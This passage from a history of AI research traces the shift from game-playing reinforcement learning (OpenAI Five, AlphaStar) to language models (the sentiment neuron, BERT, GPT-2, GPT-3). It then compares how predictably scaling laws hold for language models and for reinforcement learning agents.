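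OpenAI started with a simpler version of the game that had one player on each side. Sutskever described the bot for this version to Musk in 2017. In May 2026, Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the first bot ran on 16 processor cores, that the team doubled the cores every week, and that the bot became twice as good each time, as reported by Lopatto and Lawler (2026). He said the team kept "thinking this would peter out, but it never did".

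In self-play the cores mostly run copies of the game, so doubling them roughly doubles the experience the agent collects in a week. The figures are at least plausible. Twelve doublings take 16 cores to about 65,000, and OpenAI reported using 60,000 for the finished one-against-one bot. "Twice as good" is harder to interpret, because Brockman gave no unit, and he was recalling events from nine years earlier in a case where OpenAI's need for money was in dispute. But OpenAI did draw this lesson at the time. OpenAI dates to 2017 its discovery that it would need far more compute than it had imagined, and in July of that year Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. (He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for AGI.)

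The full team version, OpenAI Five, lost two exhibition matches to professionals in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training compute. This comparison is better evidence for the value of scale than Brockman's recollection, because both versions played publicly under similar rules. OpenAI then let anyone play against the system online for several days in an event called the Arena, where it won 7,215 games and lost 42 (a 99.4% win rate).

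OpenAI Five had trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. OpenAI estimated that it had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. A professional who has played for 20,000 hours has a little over two years of practice, so OpenAI Five had about 20,000 times as much.

OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota. It could use and face only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which are characters with their own abilities. OpenAI also excluded some items that let a player control several units at once. The system received information such as the positions and health of visible units as a list of numbers, while a person has to read the screen. Winning comes too late in a match to guide early learning, so OpenAI's researchers added rewards for things like gaining gold and killing enemies. Designing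 these rewards required knowledge of Dota, and a different game would need new ones.

Some of OpenAI's engineering for Dota 2 carried over to robotics. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) credit Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with the first version of Rapid, the software that spread training over thousands of machines. OpenAI used Rapid again, with the same learning algorithm, for Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn a block in its fingers. But the hand's network was trained from scratch and used nothing the Dota agent had learned.

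Dota's makers changed the rules during the ten months of training, and OpenAI kept enlarging the network. To keep what the agent had learned after each change, the team used what Berner and colleagues call "surgery", which fits the old weights into a new network that initially plays as the old one did. This saved months, but it depended on the old and new tasks being almost the same. It also produced a weaker agent than Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth as much compute and beat the original in more than 98% of games.

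### StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned StarCraft II by imitating people, using nearly a million recordings of human matches, and then trained by reinforcement learning against other agents. StarCraft has an element of rock-paper-scissors, since an early rush beats a player who is slowly building an economy but loses to one who has prepared defences. To stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies, DeepMind kept a league of past and present agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The league was a practical way to address one of the gaps in Sutskever's argument that self-play must always lead to improvement. It also took a lot of computing power, with 12 agents training at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days.

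In matches that DeepMind announced in January 2019, AlphaStar beat each of two professionals 5–0. It played only one of the game's three races, on one map, and it could see everything visible to its side at once, while a person has to move a camera. When DeepMind gave it a camera for a live match against one of the two, it lost. The final version, published in October 2019, used a camera-like view, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races, with a separately trained agent for each. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league on the public ladder, and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

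AlphaStar and OpenAI Five showed that, given enough compute, RL could cope with long games, hidden information and thousands of possible actions, which had been in doubt before the Atari results. Neither project showed that agents became more general as they became stronger. OpenAI Five's match against the champions was limited to 17 heroes, and DeepMind trained separate agents for each StarCraft II race.

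AlphaStar's imitation stage also weakens the idea that self-play creates strategy as "something out of nothing". In DeepMind's comparisons, agents trained without human recordings were much weaker, because random play in StarCraft rarely produces a sensible plan. OpenAI Five used hand-written rewards instead of recordings. Both systems needed some human direction for self-play to succeed, and for StarCraft the most useful direction came from a large, fixed dataset of human games.

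## From the sentiment neuron to GPT-3, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, while the Dota project was under way, three OpenAI researchers published a language model trained on four graphics processors. It learned from 82 million Amazon product reviews, a large, fixed record of human behavior like the replays of human games used in the first stage of AlphaStar. Three years later, the same line of work led to GPT-3, which could attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing a few examples, much as OpenAI had hoped a Universe agent would.

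### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) asked in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* whether a model trained only to predict the next character would learn anything about meaning. Their recurrent network read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 numbers, called units. Training took a month and consisted of a single pass through about 38 billion characters of product reviews. The trained model needed an average of 1.12 bits to encode each character, against about 1.5 for the best compression programs of 2007, though product reviews are probably easier to predict than general English.

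The researchers then froze the weights and had the model read sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences that people have labelled favourable or unfavourable. They recorded the 4,096 numbers after each sentence and fitted a simple classifier to them. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time, against 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an established neural network trained on all 6,920, and 232 to match the previous best system.

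One unit held almost all of this information. On a separate set of film reviews, a classifier that used only that unit scored 92.3%, while one that used all 4,096 scored 92.9%. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive or negative value and had the model write reviews, the tone of the reviews mostly matched. The unit therefore influenced the model's predictions rather than merely correlating with mood. The model probably developed it because an annoyed reviewer tends to stay annoyed, so tracking the mood helps the model predict later words.

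The model did worse on text that was less like product reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses it scored 95.2%, slightly below a simple classifier that counted short runs of words, and extra labels hardly helped after the first ten or so. Radford and colleagues pointed out that product reviews rarely mention hospitality or atmosphere. The model also did poorly on a test built from captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". CoinRun agents had a similar weakness when they trained on too few levels, but it was much easier to fix in a language model, because adding a new kind of text doesn't require writing a simulator or a reward.

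Sutskever co-authored the sentiment neuron paper, and two months later he told Musk that self-play was a key path to AGI. OpenAI had not yet chosen between the two approaches. Sam Altman, its chief executive, lists both the one-on-one Dota bot and the sentiment neuron among the "foundational results" of 2017 in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), though by then he knew that the sentiment neuron had led to ChatGPT.

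Brockman testified on 5 May 2026 that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and had said that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* adds that Alec Radford had demonstrated the model and, by Brockman's account, was so demoralised that he almost left AI research. Brockman told the story to show that Musk was unfit to control OpenAI, so he had a reason to make the remark sound foolish. But the output of the period was often bad. One of the review model's samples begins "I love this weapons look" and soon stops making sense. Someone who judged these models by their writing could easily have missed how much they had learned.

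### ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT

Other groups were also working on this. As Radford and colleagues acknowledged, Dai and Le had shown in 2015 that a network first trained on raw text classified documents better than the same network starting from random weights. In 2018 several groups turned this idea into the standard method for language tasks.

Earlier systems usually gave each word one fixed list of numbers, so "bank" had the same list in a sentence about a river as in a financial report. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters and colleagues (2018) replaced this with ELMo, which runs one language model forwards through a sentence and another backwards, and uses their internal states at each word to describe that word in context. Other researchers could feed these descriptions into their existing systems, and *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) reports that this cut errors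 by 6% to 20% compared with strong systems of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-1, also from 2018, was a transformer with 117 million weights. The model was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, according to a WIRED profile by Steven Levy excerpted in Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). OpenAI then fine-tuned the whole network on labelled examples of each task, such as questions and answers from Quora. After that, the pretrained network could do the task itself, without the specially designed system that every task had still needed with ELMo.

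Google's BERT followed in October. GPT-1 predicts each word only from the words before it, whereas BERT predicts missing words from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added one output layer for each task, fine-tuned the model, and set new records on eleven tasks. BERT scored 80.5% on GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, 7.7 percentage points above the previous best. Using the words on both sides helps with analyzing a finished passage, but it makes BERT awkward for writing, where the words to the right don't exist yet. Still, the results of late 2018 gave researchers good reason to prefer BERT's design.

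### GPT-2

GPT-1 and BERT still needed a labelled dataset for each task. OpenAI's next report, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), argues that researchers could not keep producing enough datasets and training objectives to reach a general system that way. A shortage of rewards had limited Universe in a similar way.

OpenAI did not train GPT-2 for specific tasks. The model had about 1.5 billion weights, 13 times as many as GPT-1, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. OpenAI tested it and smaller versions on reading comprehension, translation, summarisation and factual questions by writing each task as text for the model to continue. Although OpenAI had filtered the training data to keep only English, about 10 megabytes of French remained, and GPT-2 could translate a little between the two languages.

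Brown and colleagues note that GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and was more than 35 points behind the best systems of 2020 on a conversational reading test. GPT-2 mattered at the time because it could do these tasks at all. OpenAI also announced that it would withhold the full model for safety reasons. The announcement caused a stir in the press, according to *GPT-2*, a set of online notes on OpenAI's report on the model.

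*The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a retrospective on Radford's papers, describes this as a gradual and partly accidental discovery. Radford's group began predicting text to obtain internal descriptions that other systems could use, and only later found that the predictor could do the tasks itself.

### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-2's weak results came from its small size. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict performance from model size, data or training compute, already suggested that prediction would keep improving smoothly with scale. To test whether the ability to pick up tasks would also improve, Brown's team trained eight models with the same basic design, from 125 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, each on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from selected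 web pages, books and Wikipedia.

They tested each model under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition the prompt contained only an instruction. The one-shot condition added one worked example, and the few-shot condition added as many as would fit. The last of these is few-shot in-context learning, and one of the team's own tasks shows how it works. The team inserted random symbols between the letters of a word and asked the model to recover the word. A short prompt for this task might look like this:

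```
Remove the symbols to recover each word.
r!i/v.e r = river
c.a/n!d l/e = candle
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

The model treats all four lines as one piece of text and predicts what comes after the last equals sign. In both earlier examples, the text after the sign is the text before it without the symbols, so the most likely continuation is "succession". The software adds each predicted token to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because the weights stay fixed, the model retains nothing from the task after the prompt is gone. With an instruction alone, GPT-3 recovered about 8% of the words. One example raised this to 45%, and 100 examples raised it to 67%.

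Training only on next-token prediction can produce this ability because ordinary documents contain repeated tasks. A page may list misspelled words with their corrections, or phrases with their translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few entries will predict the rest better, so training favours models that can do this.

The table gives GPT-3's scores, in per cent, on four other tests. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge. The analogy questions come from an old American college entrance exam.

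| Test | Instruction only | One example | Many examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0, best earlier model |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0, fine-tuned model that could look up documents |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6, fine-tuned model without documents |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57, average applicant |

Larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores did, although Brown and colleagues warn against treating that average as a rigorous measure. Arithmetic improved abruptly between the two largest models. The second-largest, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit sums only about half the time even with examples,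 while GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones.

Some of GPT-3's failures were surprising given what else it could do. It scored 49.4%, no better than chance, at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It struggled to tell whether one statement followed from another. On a set of school English exams it scored about 47%, while the best fine-tuned model scored 90%. It could not spell words backwards, and it had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" When asked to correct the grammar of a sentence about renting a house cheaply, it produced good English but dropped the word "cheap".

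### Generality compared with game agents

GPT-3 achieved all of these results with the same weights, on more than two dozen existing datasets and on tasks the team had invented. On SuperGLUE, a harder, eight-task successor to GLUE, it needed fewer than eight examples per task to outscore a version of BERT fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. In OpenAI's Retro Contest, by contrast, a new task was only another Sonic level, and practice on earlier levels had raised the best score only a little. No game-playing agent of the period could take on a different kind of task after seeing a few dozen examples.

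GPT-3's breadth came with much less skill at any one task. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota, while GPT-3 scored 71.8% on SuperGLUE against 89% for the best fine-tuned model. The case for GPT-3 therefore depended on valuing breadth above peak performance. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence had also given more weight to breadth.

GPT-3's improvement on LAMBADA came partly from its size, but much of it came from examples in the prompt, which showed the model what kind of answer the test required. Brown and colleagues quote a 2020 paper in which Bisk and colleagues observed that doubling a model's size added just 1.5% on LAMBADA, and concluded that ever more hardware and data "is not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous record by 18 points. But with examples in the prompt, the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights also beat the previous record holder, which had 17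 billion.

An appraisal in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (March 2021) called GPT-3's behaviour surprising and noted that it could learn from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not, but that it beat the best trained systems on only some tests. A month earlier, *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) had raised the concern that other researchers could not easily check or repeat GPT-3's results, because OpenAI offered the model only through its own online service.

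### The objections of 2020

One worry was that GPT-3 had memorised the tests. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every question that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model again without those questions. This removed over half the questions from a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed. The exceptions included a well-known test of what pronouns refer to, where the score fell by 2.6%. The team also searched the training text for its 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. Searching for exact matches can miss reworded questions, so this evidence is good but incomplete.

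Memorisation is now a poor explanation of what language models can do in general, though it is still reasonable to suspect it on older tests, since each new model trains on a later copy of the web. Altman wrote in December 2025 that OpenAI had an AI that could outdo most of its smartest people at the most difficult intellectual competitions. He has an interest in making that claim, but such competitions usually set new problems, whose answers a model can't have memorised.

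A related objection was that GPT-3 matched surface patterns without understanding them, and its arithmetic offered evidence for both sides. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. However, its accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit additions to about 25% on four-digit problems and 10% on five-digit ones, a much steeper decline than you would expect from someone who knows how to add in columns. Some of this weakness turned out to come from making the model answer immediately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) describes work from 2022 in which models did much better at problems that need several steps of reasoning when the examples in the prompt included the intermediate steps. Even adding "Let's think step by step" helped. These findings show that the failures of 2020 were a poor measure of the method's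 limits, though they don't show that a model understands arithmetic as a person does.

If Hassabis's grounding argument was right, GPT-3 should have had trouble with physical common sense. On a test of practical questions about everyday objects, it scored 82.8%, above the best fine-tuned model but more than 10% worse than people. The team warned that test material might have leaked into the training data. This result and the question about cheese suggest that GPT-3 had learned a good deal about the physical world from text, but unevenly.

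Brown and colleagues themselves raised the objection to GPT-3 that has lasted best, which is that it had no goals. Training weighted every token equally, regardless of importance, and they thought a useful assistant might be better understood as taking actions towards a goal than as predicting text. They expected prediction alone to reach its limits, and suggested learning objectives from people, fine-tuning with RL, or adding images. OpenAI later used RL to turn its language models into assistants and then into reasoning models. The game researchers' view that a general system has to learn to act was at least partly right, even though pretraining came first.

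### Whether it could have happened sooner

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who led much of the company's work on RL, claimed in 2025 that a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3 behind the first ChatGPT, could have been built by 2018 or 2019. If he is right, OpenAI's years of work on games delayed language models more than a shortage of hardware did.

The compute figures make his claim plausible. Brown and colleagues put the training compute for their 2.7-billion-weight model at roughly 50 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 has 65 times as many weights and trained on the same number of tokens, which implies a little over 3,000 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI Five had used about 770 by April 2019. With that much compute, OpenAI could have trained a language model with around 40 billion weights on as much text as GPT-3, at a time when GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. The transformer had existed since 2017,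 and much of the web text was already available.

In 2018, OpenAI would have needed more than a large training run to reach the level of GPT-3.5, because it still had to learn how to make a language model follow instructions. It also had little reason to train a language model at that scale. Its largest one had learned from 7,000 books and needed separate training for every task, while its Dota bot had kept improving each time the team doubled its cores.

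## Predictable returns in language, erratic returns in reinforcement learning

OpenAI's Dota team learned what another doubling of its cores would do by doubling them and watching the bot play. That gives a laboratory little basis for deciding whether to pay for a run a hundred times larger. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave language researchers a better method in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They fitted formulas to small and medium-sized training runs, and the formulas predicted how larger runs would turn out.

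### The laws for language models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured the cross-entropy loss on text the models had not seen. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying a resource by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For training compute the law is

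L(C) = (C_c / C)^α

- L is the average loss per token.
- C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, assuming a model of the best size for that budget and as much text as it needs.
- C_c is a fitted constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days.
- α is a fitted exponent, about 0.050.

A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 6%, provided nothing else is in short supply. These gains are small and expensive, but the compute trend held over a hundred-million-fold range with no sign of levelling off, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since models with the same number of weights but very different depths and widths had losses within a few per cent of one another. A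 team scaling up therefore had fewer design choices to get wrong.

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the effect of model size from the effect of data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
- E, fitted at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It isn't zero because even a perfect predictor can't be sure which word a writer will choose.
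- A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having finite text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 1.2 × 10^20 here, because each token requires roughly two operations per weight to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

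If the laboratory then gets ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. The new model has 3.16 billion weights and trains on 63 billion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.24 + 0.39 = 2.32. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens rises from 7.6% to 9.8%. The laboratory can calculate this before it rents any processors, which is important because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, it can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

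The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and challenged the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

A larger disagreement was over how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times as many weights and only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both in equal proportion. Hoffmann's team traced much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and which researchers normally lower over the course of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. When they measured the loss partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high, so training on less text looked less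 effective than it would have been with a schedule set for a shorter run.

The early scaling law led laboratories to build models that were too large for their training data. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 4 trillion. They tested their recommendation with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and used about the same compute as Gopher. Their formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The early law had still correctly predicted that more compute would lower the loss, and experiments much smaller than GPT-3 were enough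 to reveal its error.

### GPT-4 and the limits of a loss forecast

OpenAI made the best-known public forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It fitted a curve of loss L against compute C, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Shortly after the main run began, and without using its results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

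The forecast depended on both a formula and training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. OpenAI developed these methods because it could not afford to try out many settings on a model of that size.

A known loss still doesn't determine how well a model will do a particular job. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. In another task, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Improvement on exams was also uneven. GPT-3.5 scored around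 the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 around the top tenth, but both got 2 out of 5 in English literature.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the problem to the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.35. Its loss on that answer falls, but it still gets the question wrong if one of the wrong answers has a probability of 0.40. To predict the score, a researcher has to know how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong answers, which can't be determined from the loss on the right answer.

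A laboratory could therefore promise its backers that a language model would reach a certain loss, but not that it would pass the bar exam. After GPT-3, it could add that lower loss had so far improved performance on many tasks at once. This was enough to justify a large training run for a language model, and no one could make a similar case for a game agent.

### Why game agents were hard to forecast

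Results from small runs are a poor basis for predicting large ones, partly because a game agent's data change with its policy. If the agents in small runs never leave the first floor of a dungeon, their results contain no information about how quickly a stronger agent will learn on the second.

Game scores also rise unevenly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but needs little further skill to reach 15 or 20. A curve fitted to weak agents' scores would fail to predict the sudden rise, and one fitted during the rise would overestimate later scores.

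Even two runs of the same program can give very different results. Training starts from random weights and involves random moves, and a number called the seed fixes all these random choices. In *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), researchers trained agents to control Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They changed only the seed between runs and averaged the runs in groups of five. Some of these averages looked as though they came from different algorithms. The researchers also found that some public code included a search for the best seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that the papers reviewed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) all used five seeds or fewer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent guide, still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Repeating each run solves this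 problem at small scale, but OpenAI could hardly have trained OpenAI Five ten times to measure how much its results depended on the seed.

Finally, settings that work in a small run may fail in a large one. Hilton and colleagues found that the best learning rate could change substantially with both model size and compute budget. If a large run performs poorly, researchers can't easily tell whether the method has reached its limit or the learning rate was wrong. Language models have this problem too, as the dispute over Kaplan's schedule shows. But language researchers can search for good settings with less noise, because their data stay the same and the loss changes smoothly.

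### Studies that found order

The first clear scaling laws for game agents came from board games. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, where two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learns entirely from self-play and uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves.

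Jones measured skill by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold rise in compute added about 500 Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%. An agent with twice its opponent's compute therefore won roughly two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and Jones found no sudden jumps. All the training took about 500 hours on graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the compute used for OpenAI Five.

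Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, extended this to Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players also rotate parts of the board. They trained each configuration with six random seeds. In both games, a player's strength, whose logarithm gives the Elo rating, grew as compute to the power 0.55. This equals about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, less than half the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested the game or the network design as possible causes.

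Such a law might have been useful to DeepMind. Neumann and Gros calculate that if the trend from these small games also holds for Go and chess, AlphaZero's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because Go and chess are much larger games and AlphaZero used a different kind of network. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that these laws let researchers choose the model size and compute budget before training, but by then the leading laboratories had already turned to language.

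Most video games have no opponent against whom to calculate a rating. Hilton and colleagues, all at OpenAI, dealt with this by replacing the score with what they called intrinsic performance. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute with which any model in the same family, of whatever size, reaches the same average score. Suppose the cheapest way to average 15 points at StarPilot takes 10^15 operations. Every agent that averages 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute its own training took. Measured like this, progress followed

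I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (E_c/E)^α_E

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of weights, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are fitted constants. This is almost the same as one of Kaplan's formulas for language. It held for CoinRun, StarPilot and another simple video game, for one-against-one Dota 2, and for a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits.

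Intrinsic performance helps a team choose the size of its network, but a funder can't use it to predict how well a larger agent will play. Compute can be converted back into a score only if someone has already trained an agent that reaches that score. The constants also differed between tasks. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota as on the digits task, whereas earlier work on generative models had found a factor of only about 20 between small images and language. A law for one game is therefore a poor guide to how much training the next will need. The evidence is also somewhat favourable to RL, because Hilton and colleagues chose video games whose results varied relatively little between runs.

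### The DeepMind study of October 2026

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and two colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to predict what Hilton's method could not. They trained agents on StarPilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. Craftax is a survival and exploration game in which an agent fights enemies and descends through the levels of a dungeon. The agents learned with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method that also trains the network to estimate future reward.

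They began with the settings, trying seven learning rates, seven batch sizes (the amount of experience behind each update) and four model sizes at each of several compute budgets, and repeating runs with different seeds. They fitted power laws to the best settings at budgets up to 10^16 operations and tested the laws' predictions at 10^17. In StarPilot the predicted settings gave an average score of 32.0, against 32.3 for the best settings they found by searching. In Craftax the average scores were 63.5 and 64.8.

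Next they used the predicted settings to study how performance varied with model size, training ten seeds for each configuration. To get Elo ratings without a second player, they ran every trained agent on the same set of levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win. This avoids much of the problem of uneven rewards, because a win counts the same whether the margin is one point or a ten-point bonus.

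Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, on a scale where an agent that moves at random has a rating of zero. Zheng and colleagues fitted the line to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 operations, checked it at 10^18, and then trained one final model size in each game at 10^19.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Elo gain for each tenfold rise in compute | 241 | 224 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^18 operations | 1,152 | 2,043 |
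| Best Elo at 10^18 | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Predicted Elo at 10^19 | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Elo reached at 10^19 | 1,312 | 2,186 |

A similar line fitted to average scores did much worse. In StarPilot it matched the smaller runs but predicted the larger one poorly, and in Craftax it didn't match even the smaller runs. The forecast for the best model size at 10^18 operations was 31% too high in StarPilot, an error that hardly affected performance, and 3% too high in Craftax.

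The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. It trained on 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent trained on 4 billion, so the comparison shows what planned use of compute can achieve but provides little evidence about learning from limited experience.

At 10^19 operations, both agents fell about 80 points short of the forecast. The forecast was still useful, since an agent at the predicted rating would have beaten the real one on only about 61% of levels. The shortfall in Craftax may be more serious, because the agent gained only about 98 points from 10^18 to 10^19, less than half the 224 that the line implies. Zheng and colleagues tried only one model size at the largest budget, so a better choice might have closed some of the gap, but the result could also be an early sign of levelling off. Even the largest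 run was small, at about a ninth of a petaflop/s-day. OpenAI Five used more than 6,000 times as much.

At low budgets, Craftax also broke the usual rule that more compute favours a larger model. The larger of two models did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the game's structure is the cause. Agents first learn to defeat enemies, which earns rewards and is fairly easy. Later they discover how to enter the dungeon, and since the entrance is open from the start, they stop fighting on the first level. The network can lose one skill to make room for the other, so it doesn't need more weights, and a smaller model can train on more frames with the same compute. The changes in agents' success at the two tasks fit this explanation, but the researchers present it as a conjecture.

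They conclude that RL environments do not necessarily all follow a scaling law. Smooth progress depends on how an environment's rewards interact with the learning method, and another game might have more traps of this kind, or worse ones. They tested only A2C, and a different algorithm might avoid the trap in Craftax.

The study weakens the contrast between predictable returns in language models and erratic returns in game agents. Some of the erratic results came from the choice of measure and from poorly tuned settings, both of which can be fixed. Elo measures how often one agent beats another, but not whether either can finish the dungeon. Cross-entropy loss has a similar limit, since it doesn't measure whether a language model will pass an exam.

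More importantly, one forecast covers much more in language than in reinforcement learning. A single scaling law for language describes a model trained on text about medicine, law, cookery and programming, which can attempt tasks in all of them. A scaling law for Craftax covers only that game, and a laboratory that wants a forecast for another game has to train hundreds of small agents to find out whether a law exists there. Even a perfect Craftax forecast in 2019 would have justified spending only on a better Craftax player. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws to reinforcement learning on language models as well.

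### The Bitter Lesson

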